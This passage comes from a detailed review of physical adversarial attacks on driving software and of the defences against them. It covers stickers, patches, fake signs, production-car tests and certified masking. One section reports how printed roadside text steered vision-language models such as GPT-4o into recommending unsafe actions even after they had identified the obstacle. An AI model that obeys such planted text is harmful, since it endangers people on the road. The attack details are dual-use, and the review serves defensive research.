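Tencent Keen Security Lab had also tried to make the car miss a real lane line. This worked only with markings so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, and the lab concluded that the lane recognition was robust against this kind of attack. It suspected that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly hidden lines. Software that can detect faint or broken lines may also mistake a few stray marks for a line, and the lab used this weakness for its second attack. At a junction, the car mistook small stickers for the continuation of its lane and followed them towards the wrong side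 of the road.

The lab gives no success rate, and the software dates from 2018. Tesla replied that the driver could override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. This answer is weaker for a car that leaves its lane in 0.9 s than for one that turns slowly across a junction, because the driver has less time to react.

Sato and colleagues later tested false lane lines drawn on roads that already had real ones. The false lines succeeded in 2.5% to 54% of scenarios, depending on their length, and did worse than the computed patches at every length. False lines therefore seem most dangerous at junctions and other places without real markings.

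Some newer systems build a map as they drive, using several cameras around the vehicle to locate road edges, lane dividers and pedestrian crossings. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* that such software tends to draw roads as symmetrical. They selected 100 scenes in which one road edge turned away while the other ran fairly straight, as at a fork. Without any attack, one model drew 31 of these roads as symmetrical and another drew 60.

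A computed patch at the roadside made planning errors more common. One version, meant to hide a turn by straightening the road edge in the map, raised the share of scenes in which the planning software could not reach at least one of its destinations from 27% to 44%. A second version, which moved the turn closer in the map, raised the share in which a planned path crossed the real road edge from 10% to 21%. Failing to find a route is mainly a nuisance, but following a path across the road edge could take the vehicle off the road.

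With the second version, the map's average precision, the standard accuracy score, fell only from 47.1% to 44.5%, even though the share of scenes with unsafe paths doubled. Lou and colleagues obtained these figures by applying a planner to separate frames from a public collection of recorded drives, so no car followed the planned paths. They also produced mapping errors on a test vehicle in five real scenes, using patches or a bright light.

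A false road edge could stay in a vehicle's map after the patch is gone. Some companies merge the maps that their vehicles build, and Lou and colleagues warn that one bad map could mislead every vehicle that uses the shared version. The operator would then have to correct the map even after the patch was removed. A vehicle with an independent map made before the patch appeared could notice the conflict as it drove.

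### Hidden stop signs in a complete driving system

Simulated attacks on stop signs gave a very different result. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang and colleagues tested published hiding attacks on a simulated vehicle that included a tracker, the planner from Baidu's Apollo and a braking controller. They filmed printed signs from 45 m down to 4 m away and measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance bands. They then made the detector in the SVL simulator miss the sign at the same rates.

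The researchers tested five combinations of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. The simulated car never ran the stop sign, even though the attacks' average success rates against the detectors alone ranged from 5% to 71%.

The main reason is that the attacks were weak at the distances that mattered. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 m to stop. The stickers from *Seeing isn't Believing* left the sign detectable in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 m, so the tracker had registered it before the car had to brake. The 71% figure comes from Eykholt and colleagues' method against the YOLO v2 detector, and averages all nine distance bands. In the five bands beyond 20 m, the detector never found the untouched sign either. In the four nearer bands, the attack's average success rate was only 35%.

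The absence of violations also depends on hard braking. Stopping from 30 mph within 15 m requires a deceleration of about 6 m/s², assuming the car brakes immediately. Wang and colleagues repeated one attack at 35 mph with gentler braking of 3.4 m/s². The car ran the sign in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with Autoware's. With hard braking, it stopped every time under both settings.

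The simulation may also have understated the attack's effect, because it dropped detections at random within each distance band. If an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames at random, the chance of missing it in any given six consecutive frames is only about 5%. In real footage, misses cluster together, so a tracker would drop the sign more often.

Wang and colleagues then recomputed the attacks for the distances at which a missed detection can still affect the stop. The violation rate rose from zero to an average of about 70%, with a range of 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed. The average excludes cases in which the car ran the sign even when it was untouched. The earlier attacks had failed largely because their designers ignored braking distance, so their zero violation rate is not good evidence that trackers and planners protect a car.

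Attacks that hide pedestrians needed less improvement. A patterned T-shirt from earlier research led to collisions in 47% of simulated runs with its original pattern, and in 82% after the researchers recomputed the pattern in the same way.

Some newer driving systems use a single network to plan a path directly from sensor data, without a separate sign detector or tracker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against four such planners on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths on recorded drives. On one drive, the patch succeeded against all four planners. Across the full set of drives, it was much weaker against at least one of them, reducing the driving score by no more than 3.3%. Success in one well-chosen scene is therefore weak evidence of how a planner would behave elsewhere.

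### Vehicles that take advice from a language model

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. In an experimental vehicle, the software sends the model camera images and a prompt about what the vehicle should do, then converts an answer such as "brake" into a command. The images may also contain words, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the developer's instructions from text that a stranger has put at the roadside.

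In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this weakness at the University of California, Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins University, using a computer search to choose the wording and colours of printed signs. Unlike the usual adversarial patches, these signs carry readable text, and they do not have to imitate an official sign. Passers-by may recognise the text as suspicious and report it, which could help road authorities. However, the attack also worked in Chinese and Spanish, which fewer people might understand in an English-speaking area.

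The driving test used DriveLM, a system in which a model answers a series of questions about six camera images. Burbano and colleagues added the signs digitally to still images from recorded drives. On images that they had not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action in 81.9% of cases, compared with 2.1% without a sign. InternVL, an open model, did so in 51.3% of cases with a sign and 33.1% without one, so the sign accounts for only about 18 percentage points.

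heise online's *Manipulated Road Signs* reported that simulated cars had driven over pedestrian crossings while people were using them. In fact, the driving test scored a model's answers to still images, and no simulated car moved.

The researchers also tested printed signs with a small robotic car while another blocked its path. Without a sign, GPT-4o wrongly recommended going ahead in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign nearby. InternVL's rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% with the sign on the vehicle and 42.1% with it nearby. These figures count the models' answers to photographs taken from the robot's position, not collisions. The study's closed-loop test used a simulated drone choosing between two rooftops. The drone always landed on the safe roof when there was no sign, but landed on the unsafe one in 92% of runs with a sign.

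In one of the robot tests, GPT-4o identified the obstacle and mentioned the risk of a collision, but still recommended going ahead because of the sign. Better detection would not have corrected this error, since the model had already recognised the obstacle. An emergency brake triggered by measured distance, regardless of any text, might still stop the vehicle in time. Burbano and colleagues point out that ignoring all text is impractical because vehicles sometimes have to follow written instructions from people directing traffic.

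Computed patterns without readable words can mislead these models. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose models report a stop sign that was not there. They used 992 still images and computed a separate patch for each one, using other models as stand-ins for the targets. When they asked the models which object was most likely to affect the car's next decision, the attack succeeded in 40.3% of cases on GPT-4o, 26.1% on GPT-4.1 and 14.5% on Claude Sonnet 4.

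Even the lower rates are notable because this is a transfer attack. But Guo and colleagues fitted each patch to one photograph, so it might not keep working as a car approached. They tried physical patches in only ten real scenes, and they left out models built specifically for driving, which they considered too closely fitted to particular datasets. Newer models have since replaced the commercial ones they tested, so the exact rates are of limited use.

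Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, tested three driving models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, on a sequence of images with roadside patches placed in the CARLA simulator. In one scenario, a pedestrian crossed in front of a car travelling at 30 km/h. In the other, a car travelling at 85 km/h had a concrete barrier to its right, and the patch was meant to make the model recommend turning towards the barrier.

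The models gave the attacker's chosen advice in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without a patch. The advice stayed wrong for an average of six to eight sampled frames in a row, which is about three seconds or more because the samples were half a second apart. Waiting for several consistent answers would therefore not have helped. In the pedestrian scenario, the attack worked best at roughly 10 to 25 m, the range in which a car at 30 km/h has to decide whether to brake.

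LeapVAD mentioned the pedestrian in 48.2% of attacked frames but gave the unsafe advice in 68.4%. These figures add up to 116.6%, so it must have done both in at least 16.6% of the frames. As in the robot test, the model sometimes identified the danger and still gave unsafe advice.

Fernandez and colleagues describe their experiments as closed-loop and report how often the advice was unsafe, but they give no collision rate. Their results show that the error can last long enough to matter, but not how often the car would have hit the pedestrian or the barrier.

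### What the simulations leave out

The tests differ in whether an error could change what the camera saw next, and in what their success rates count:

| Test | What the result counts | Could an error change the next view? |
|---|---|---|
| Sato and colleagues, recorded drives | Departures from the lane | Yes, through shifted recordings |
| Sato and colleagues, simulator | Collisions | Yes |
| Sato and colleagues, real car | Collisions with boxes | The car moved, but the errors came from an earlier simulation |
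| Chen and colleagues | Accidents | Yes, with errors added to the model's output |
| Wang and colleagues | Stop signs run | Yes, with detection rates taken from video |
| Lou and colleagues, recorded scenes | Failed or unsafe planned paths | No, separate frames |
| Burbano and colleagues, cars | Unsafe answers | No, still images |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone | Unsafe landings | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | False descriptions | No, still images |
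| Fernandez and colleagues | Unsafe advice per frame | Described as closed-loop, but with no collision rate |

None of the closed-loop car tests controlled the vehicle using images from a real camera moving towards a printed patch. A real camera adds glare, motion blur and changes in exposure, which could weaken a pattern or make a genuine lane line harder to see. The simulated weather was also favourable. Wang and colleagues used a sunny day at noon, and Chen and colleagues used a dry road on a bright morning. Sato and colleagues lit their paper road at up to 1,210 lux, similar to an overcast midday, so their lighting tests did not cover direct sunlight.

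Most of the simulated vehicles also lacked the sensors and stored maps that many robotaxis carry. Fernandez and colleagues chose systems that use only cameras. The results may therefore overstate the risk to vehicles with more sensors or a stored map and be more relevant to cars that rely on cameras alone.

The largest gap concerns proprietary software. Sato and colleagues chose OpenPilot partly because it was the only production lane-centring system with public code. They tested patches on three versions of its lane model. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they were computed for, but only 63% of the time on average when moved to another version. The researchers could not test whether the patches would work on Tesla's or General Motors' systems. They also had no private test track on which to put a patch in front of a moving car.

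## Tests on cars people can buy

Carmakers keep their sign-reading software secret, but anyone who has the car can put up a sign, drive past it and watch the dashboard. An attack in such a test is always a transfer attack, meaning it was developed on a different model. The test covers the whole chain from camera to display, including parts that outsiders may not know exist. But researchers see only the end result and have to guess which part of the car resisted the attack or failed.

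### Early tests on a few cars

The earliest of these tests covered only one or a few cars. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues drove a production car around a track in Israel's Negev desert at 30 to 70 km/h, past ordinary and altered speed limit signs. About 40% of the altered signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. The team had preselected the altered signs, starting with about 1,500 designs, trying them on a second classifier, and printing only some of those that did well.

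The 40% is hard to compare with later figures because of how the team scored the results. Some signs made the car's sign reader freeze for about a minute, and the team counted these as successes. They counted a failure when the car showed nothing at all, although that is the aim of a hiding attack.

The best-known result comes from the security company McAfee. *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) reported that two Tesla models from 2016 read an altered 35 mph sign as 85 mph. In a demonstration, the cruise control adopted the false limit and the car began to speed up until the driver braked. This seemed to happen only with the first version of that cruise control function. The team began with computed stickers and then found that a much simpler alteration also worked, so the final alteration was not strictly an adversarial patch.

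McAfee reported its findings to Tesla and the camera's supplier, Mobileye, in the autumn of 2019. Neither expressed any plans to fix the cars already on the road, although Mobileye said that newer versions of its camera handled these cases. In what McAfee calls very limited testing, a 2020 vehicle with the newest camera did not appear to make the mistake.

Cyber@BGU's *Signs from above* describes a related demonstration at an Israeli university, in which a drone projected a fake speed limit sign onto a building. A Mobileye unit in a passing Renault alerted the driver that the limit had risen from 30 to 90 km/h. The unit only informs the driver and cannot accelerate the car. Because people can also read the projected sign, it is closer to a counterfeit sign than to an adversarial patch.

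Two later teams worked mainly on research models, but each also tested one car. Jia and colleagues used the 2021 car that failed to display the right limit for two altered signs. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (2023) reports an appearing attack in which a Tesla Model 3 detected 73% of printed AI-generated pictures as stop signs. Wang and colleagues asked both teams and learned that they had made only one attempt per attack test, so a lucky angle or a passing cloud could have decided a result.

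### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang and colleagues presented the first larger test at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from model years 2023 and 2024, labelled C1 to C4. To protect the manufacturers, they list five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) without saying which one they did not test. C1 recognised only stop signs, C3 and C4 recognised only speed limit signs, and C2 recognised both.

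The team chose three hiding attacks that had already transferred between research models in physical tests: Robust Physical Perturbations, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the one by Jia and colleagues. None of the code was public, so they rebuilt all three. On the original models, two came within about three percentage points of their published success rates and the third exceeded its published rate, so poor rebuilding probably doesn't explain failures on the cars.

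The researchers computed each of three attacks on two surrogate models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which are public detectors that stand in for a car's secret one. They tested the attacks on five pairings of car and sign, running each of the 30 combinations three times. The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph speed limit sign.

The runs took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. The driver started beyond the range at which the car could detect an untouched sign and approached at 5 mph, the most the site allowed. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the right sign when the driver needed it, which was before passing a stop sign or at the moment of passing a speed limit sign, because these cars display a new limit only once it applies. All four cars recognised the untouched signs in every run.

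| Attack | Surrogate | C1, stop | C2, stop | C2, C3 and C4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Robust Physical Perturbations | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
| Jia and colleagues | YOLO v5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |
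| Jia and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 9 |

Two combinations succeeded in every run and 28 never did, for a success rate of 6.67% (6 of 90 runs). The average transfer rate in the three original papers was 51.6%. The gap is very wide, though the comparison is rough because the original papers scored detectors on images and the car test scored whole passes.

An attack's transfer rate between research models was a poor predictor of whether it would work on production cars. Robust Physical Perturbations had the lowest published transfer rate, 18.9%, but fooled C2 in all three runs with one of the surrogates. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8%, but fooled none of the four cars, despite its earlier success on the 2021 car. Wang and colleagues speculate that C2's maker may have tuned stop sign detection to avoid false alarms, or that new detector designs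 take years to reach production cars. They could not test either idea from outside.

With only three runs per sign on each car, a single "0 of 3" is weak evidence that an attack does not work. An attack that worked on half of all passes would still fail three times in a row one time in eight. The overall rate is much more reliable, and the team reports it as statistically significant. More runs would have been difficult to arrange, because testing 14 signs three times took over two hours per car, and the light, which strongly affects these attacks, would have changed during a longer session.

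The team estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because it counts all sales by the five listed brands, including the brand the team did not test and every model that may have different cameras or software.

Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars. But because the cars are anonymous, owners cannot find out whether theirs is C2, and outsiders cannot check whether its maker has since fixed the problem.

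### A memory for signs

While investigating why most attacks failed, the team found that some cars keep a sign in memory after it is out of view, a feature that research on sign attacks had overlooked. They parked each car, showed it a roadside sign for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had stood. In every run, C2 kept the stop sign on its display until it had passed the spot, and C2, C3 and C4 displayed the speed limit when they passed it. C1 did not retain the stop sign in any run.

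An ordinary tracker could not keep a sign in memory this long, because it typically drops an object within three seconds of last detecting it. The three cars evidently store the sign's type and location and clear the entry only when they reach that location, a method called spatial memorisation. This is sensible in ordinary driving, where a lorry may block the view of a sign that still applies.

This memory is a serious obstacle to a hiding attack. The pattern has to keep the sign hidden throughout the approach, because a single second of clear detection is enough for the car to store it. The same memory helps an appearing attack, which needs to work only briefly. The car then retains the false sign even if it detects nothing there in later frames.

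A car that reads a sign correctly early on keeps that reading when the patch begins to work at closer range. Few protections fit so easily into the time available, because the car does not have to recognise an attack or run an extra check.

Memory cannot be the whole explanation, though. C1 had none and still resisted all six stop-sign attacks, so something else protected it, perhaps only that the patterns did not transfer to its detector. C2 remembered stop signs but still missed them in two combinations. Those two attacks must have hidden the sign for almost the entire approach, which takes more than 20 seconds at 5 mph. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor, and the evidence supports little more than that. Nobody outside the companies can turn the memory off and repeat the test.

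### From single stretches to a whole pass

The effect of memory is easy to calculate under simple assumptions. Let t be the shortest time for which a car must detect a sign in order to store it. At speed v the car covers a distance v·t in that time, so an approach of length d contains

m = d/(v·t)

stretches, each long enough to store the sign. Let x be the chance that an attack succeeds in any one stretch, and assume that the stretches are independent.

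A hiding attack has to succeed in all m stretches. The probability is x multiplied by itself m times:

hiding = x^m

An appearing attack fails only if it fails in every stretch. The chance of failing in one is 1 − x, so

appearing = 1 − (1 − x)^m

If x = 0.5 and m = 5, the hiding attack succeeds with probability 0.5⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%, and the appearing attack with probability 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. Averaging over frames would give 50% for both.

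| Success in each stretch | Hiding, m = 2 | Hiding, m = 5 | Appearing, m = 2 | Appearing, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 0.03% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 75% | 97% |
| 80% | 64% | 33% | 96% | 99.97% |
| 95% | 90% | 77% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

In this model, memory never makes a hiding attack more likely to succeed or an appearing attack less likely to succeed. Because x is between 0 and 1, x^m is at most x. Likewise, (1 − x)^m is at most 1 − x, so the appearing attack succeeds with probability at least x.

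Wang and colleagues regard values of m from 2 to 5 as realistic, because a sign is in view for at least two to five seconds at normal speeds and the cars stored it within one second. They ran their own test at much lower speed. If t is one second, a 50 m approach contains about 22 stretches at 5 mph but four or five at 25 mph. An attack with a 90% chance of success in each stretch would hide the sign on about 10% of passes at the lower speed and 62% at the higher one. The slow approach therefore made the attack harder, and some of the 28 failures might have been successes at road speed. Faster driving also blurs the image, which could affect both the pattern and the sign.

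The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a pattern that works at 20 m will probably work at 18 m too. In the extreme case, where an attack works for the whole approach or not at all, hiding succeeds with probability x however large m is. The car tests look much more like this extreme, because every combination gave the same result in all three runs. The formulas give good reason to distrust averages over frames, but they don't reliably predict what a particular car will do.

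Neither formula covers attacks that make the car read one sign as another, such as those by McAfee and by Morgulis and colleagues. If the car keeps its first reading, the outcome depends on what it reads on the stretch farthest from the sign. If a newer reading replaces the old one, the speed limit the car adopts depends on what it reads on the last stretch before the sign. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule their cars follow.

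### The published attacks scored again

Real attacks do not succeed equally often at every distance. For a second look at the published attacks, the team therefore filmed printed stop signs out to 30 m and measured success in six bands of 5 m. With n bands and success rates f₁ to fₙ, the hiding formula becomes

hiding = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

which reduces to x^m when all the rates are equal. The storage time t is unknown for real cars, so the team averaged the result over values from 0.05 s to 1 s, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They scored each attack on the model it originally targeted and then on six other detectors.

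| Hiding attack | Original model, frames | Original model, with memory | Six other models, frames | Six other models, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Physical Perturbations | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

These figures are calculated from footage, and no production car was involved. The figure for Robust Physical Perturbations drops from 56.8% to 6.6% because the attack is weak at close range. It hid the sign in nearly every frame beyond 20 m but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 m, and that low rate reduces the whole product.

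The 6.6% also depends heavily on how long the car takes to store a sign, which is unknown. At 35 mph, the formula with the same band rates gives roughly 20% if storing a sign takes a full second, and less than 1% if it takes a quarter of a second. The 12.6% average across the six other detectors is roughly in the same range as the 6.67% measured on the cars. This fits the idea that memory matters, though a poor match between detectors would also produce low rates.

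Scores for appearing attacks move the other way. On its original model, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* had about three times the per-frame success rate of the paper's appearing attack. When the calculation included memory, the appearing attack scored 87.6% and the hiding attack 45.1%. On the six other detectors, the appearing attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

Some refinements to attacks also appear to add little once memory is taken into account. One design feature from *Seeing isn't Believing* raised the success of an appearing attack from under 70% of frames to over 80%. After rescoring for memory, the increase was only from 98.2% to 100%.

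### Signs that are not there

The formulas suggest that appearing attacks should do well on production cars, but the four-car test covered only hiding attacks. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), a team that partly overlaps with the earlier one, have since tested appearing attacks in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an AI image generator to make pictures that detectors mistake for traffic signs. Theirs seems to be the only test of printed attacks on production sign readers published since the four-car study.

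They used two cars from leading brands, again without naming them. One picture imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign and another a warning sign for children crossing. They placed the pictures straight ahead of the car or off to the side, and made ten drives in each scenario on a sunny afternoon. An observer in the back seat watched the displays. Between runs they moved the car away from the site and made sure its memory was clear, so that one success could not carry over into the next run. The attack succeeded in 97% of drives overall.

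The 97% is far higher than the 6.67%, and memory probably accounts for part of the difference. The new pictures also transferred much better than the older appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*. In digital tests with stop signs on eight detectors, they succeeded in 82.7% of cases on average, compared with 17.0% for the older attack. The two production-car studies differ in the kind of attack, its quality, the cars and the signs, and no one has run both attacks on the same car. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the 97%, which comes from only two cars and two kinds of sign, is weak evidence about other brands.

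They also asked 121 people about the pictures. Only 21% thought they were real signs of the type in question, compared with 90% for a genuine sign. 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life, so a fair number of passers-by might find it odd. But an odd picture near a road is not obviously a safety problem, and an inspector who checks only the official signs would not find it, because the attack does not touch a real sign.

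Most recent work still doesn't test production cars. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tested a patch on a real speed limit sign, but used photographs taken from less than 5 m away and four research models. Zimmer and colleagues drove past their signs with their own camera mounted at the rear-view mirror.

### From the dashboard to the brakes

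Apart from McAfee's demonstration, all these tests measured the sign reader's output, not how the car drove. The two can differ a great deal, because the correct sign may appear on the display too late for the car to brake.

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, for example, the attack on its original model hid the stop sign in at least 99% of frames in every distance band beyond 15 m, and was less reliable only closer in. If each band counts as one stretch, the sign would stay hidden all the way on 39% of passes. On the other 61%, a car that remembers detected signs would display it, so the attack would count as a failure. But the sign would stay hidden down to 15 m on 99% of passes, and a car at 25 mph needs those 15 m to stop even with hard braking. On nearly all of the 61%, the car would therefore detect the sign too late to stop at the line.

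The 99% may be too high. In an earlier simulation study by much the same group, the same stickers rarely hid the sign between 15 and 20 m, and at that rate the car would usually have stored it in time. When a car has to brake for the sign, memory helps only if the first clear reading comes before the braking point, which the scores do not take into account.

Late detection can also weaken appearing attacks. When Ma and colleagues tested their appearing attack in a simulator, the car stopped needlessly in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older appearing attacks, which the researchers attribute to those attacks' short range. In real footage, the detector picked up the pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing* only from about 15 m, and the new one from 30 m. A false detection in any one stretch of the approach is enough to put a sign on the dashboard, but the car may need more warning before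 it reacts.

Checking the dashboard display is a reasonable way to test a car that only shows the driver the signs it reads. The tests are less informative about cars that adjust their speed to those signs. McAfee showed that a misread sign can make such a car accelerate, but its result concerns cars from 2016 and a function that worked only under particular conditions.

None of these teams tested a robotaxi. Robotaxi companies do not generally sell their vehicles or rent them out for outsiders to drive. The temporary signs on the parking roof were not on any map, so a robotaxi would have lost one of its main advantages there. Wang and colleagues saw this as useful, because any correct reading had to come from the camera. No published test shows whether robotaxis also keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it.

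## Tests of defences inside the vehicle, and whether they are fast enough

A defence inside the vehicle has to correct a false reading, or at least flag it, while the car still has room to respond. In the earlier example of a car approaching a stop sign at 35 mph, the defence has 0.1 s to spare if the car brakes comfortably and 1.6 s if it brakes hard. Most researchers have not worked to such a time limit. Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri reviewed 237 papers in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*. Of the 115 that dealt with defences, only 33 concerned autonomous systems, and the rest came from general image recognition.

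A defence runs on every sign the car passes, and few of those signs have patches. A small loss of accuracy on clean signs can therefore outweigh a large gain on patched ones.

### Training on attacked images

In adversarial training, developers create patches designed to fool their own model, add images of the patches to the training data with the correct labels, and retrain the model. This adds no computation while the car is driving.

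In *AdROD*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small YOLO detector on patched stop signs. Three published hiding attacks succeeded in 15% to 19% of test images against this detector, compared with 70% to 85% against the ordinary one. Mean average precision on clean images fell from 56.2 to 53.9. The training protected other objects less. Patches on cars still succeeded in 50% to 61% of images, and patches on people worked about as well as they had without the training.

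Another approach uses a large vision-language model to guide the training of a smaller sign classifier. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, four classifiers trained this way read a patched speed limit sign correctly in 12 of 16 cases, compared with 6 of 16 for the ordinarily trained versions. The sample is small, and the researchers computed the patches on other models, leaving tests of attacks with direct access to the defended model for later work.

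### Finding a patch and covering it

A masking defence searches the image for an area that looks like a patch, blanks or smooths it, and passes the cleaned image to the detector. Some versions look for sharp local contrast, while others use a second neural network trained to recognise patches or normal images.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, using patches on pedestrians instead of signs. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision for people was 30.7 under attack. NutNet raised it to 76.5 and took 71 ms per image. PAD did almost as well, at 76.1, but took about 30 s per image. The fastest defence, SAC, took 44 ms and reached 60.9.

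Masking can also cover the wrong object. In Zheng and colleagues' photographs of printed patches, PAD often mistook people for patches and masked them. Traffic signs could be even more likely to be masked because, like patches, they are flat, brightly coloured and sharply different from their surroundings.

Most of these defences depend on patches resembling those they were designed for. Against two kinds of patch made to look like natural pictures, SAC changed the detection score by less than 0.2 points and NutNet raised it by 7 to 10 points, though these patches did less damage to begin with. Wu and colleagues found that SAC made no difference to any of the four attacks they tried on stop signs.

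### How a certified defence works

A certified defence comes with a mathematical guarantee against every patch up to a stated size. The best-known example, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image in turn and compares the classifier's answers. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied it to German traffic signs. It works as follows:

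1. Choose a set of square masks so that at least one of them completely covers any patch of the stated size, wherever it lies. If the patch is p pixels wide and the masks are s pixels apart, each mask must be p + s − 1 pixels wide. Saxena and colleagues used 36 masks in a six-by-six grid.
2. Make 36 copies of the image, each with one mask, and classify them all. If the answers agree, return that answer.
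3. If they disagree, take each copy whose answer differs from the majority and add a second mask in every position. If its answer never changes, return it. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

The proof starts with a clean image that the classifier labels correctly under every pair of masks. If someone adds a patch of the permitted size, one of the masks will cover it completely. The patched image under that mask is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the classifier labels it correctly, and still does when any second mask is added.

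If all 36 answers agree, they must agree on the right one. If the right answer is in the minority, it passes the test in step 3. Wrong minority answers always fail that test, because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right answer. So if the right answer is the majority, the method returns it. This holds even if the attacker knows the defence.

With 36 masks there are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations, counting single masks as well as pairs. To certify an image, a tester has to check all of them and know the correct label. A car on the road only has to classify the image, which takes 36 runs of the classifier when the answers agree and up to 666 when they do not, compared with one run for an undefended classifier.

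The proof fails if the patch is even slightly larger than the stated size, because the patch could then lie where no mask covers it completely, leaving part of it visible in every copy. Larger masks restore the guarantee but hide more of the sign. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, reports fairly strong guarantees for patches up to 2% of the image, weaker ones from 8%, and almost none at 32%.

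A certified defence's guarantee can also depend on the number of patches. According to *MRCert* (2026), two earlier certified defences could not certify any image against two patches that each covered about 5% of the image. The patched sign in the 16-case test above had more than one sticker, so a guarantee for a single patch would not have applied to it.

Signs are particularly hard to certify because a single mask can hide the digits of a speed limit. With ordinary training, Saxena and colleagues' better classifier could be certified on only 4.8% of test images. Training it on images with pairs of masks already in place raised the figure to 60.0% for patches covering up to 2.4% of the image. The other 40% of images have no guarantee, though they may not be vulnerable. Under digital patches, the defended classifier was right 85.7% of the time, compared with 76.6% for an ordinary, undefended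 classifier.

On clean signs, the defence cut accuracy from 99.2% to 93.7%, making errors about eight times as common. It raised accuracy on patched signs by 9.1 percentage points. By these figures, it would improve overall accuracy only if more than 38% of the signs a car met were patched. An error caused by an attack may do more harm than an ordinary one, but the difference would have to be very large to justify running this defence on every sign.

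### Making the guarantee cheaper

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PatchCURE*, measured how much this masking slows classification of everyday photographs on a workstation graphics card. An undefended classifier processed 191.7 images a second, while PatchCleanser processed 2.1.

Their remedy is to split the classifier in two. The first part runs once per image, and each feature it extracts depends on only a small region, called its receptive field. A patch can then spoil only a limited number of features. If the patch is p pixels wide, the receptive field r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields s pixels apart, the number of spoiled features in each direction is at most

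⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With p = 32, r = 17 and s = 8, that is 6. The masks now cover features instead of pixels, and only the second part of the classifier has to run repeatedly.

The fastest version handled 189.9 images a second, almost as many as the undefended classifier. But it certified only 44.2% of images against patches covering 2% of the picture, compared with 61.1% for PatchCleanser, and its accuracy on clean images was 78.3% instead of 82.5%. Small receptive fields save time but make it harder for the classifier to recognise the whole object.

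Using fewer masks is another option. *PatchDEMUX* cut the number from 36 to 16, which reduced the combinations from 666 to 136 and lowered average precision by at most two points.

In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) dropped the second round of masks. They place the masks so that k of them completely cover any patch of the stated size. They report certifying 75.5% of everyday photographs against a 2% patch, compared with 62.1% for PatchCleanser on the same kind of model, but they publish no running time.

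Their guarantee also may not hold in every case. When the answers disagree, the method returns the one that appears exactly k times, or the majority answer if no answer does. A mask that covers most of a patch may be enough to neutralise it, which would give the right answer more than k votes. If a wrong answer still had the majority, the rule as described would return it. PatchCleanser uses its second round to settle such cases.

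### Checks across time and between sensors

*A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks* (Mu, 2024) describes software that compares the detector's output with its output from half a second earlier, since a sign that was in view then should normally still be there. If the two differ by more than a set amount, the software traces which pixels caused the change, covers them, and runs the detector again. Under attack, this raised mean average precision from 22 to 36, while the score on clean video fell from 46 to 44.

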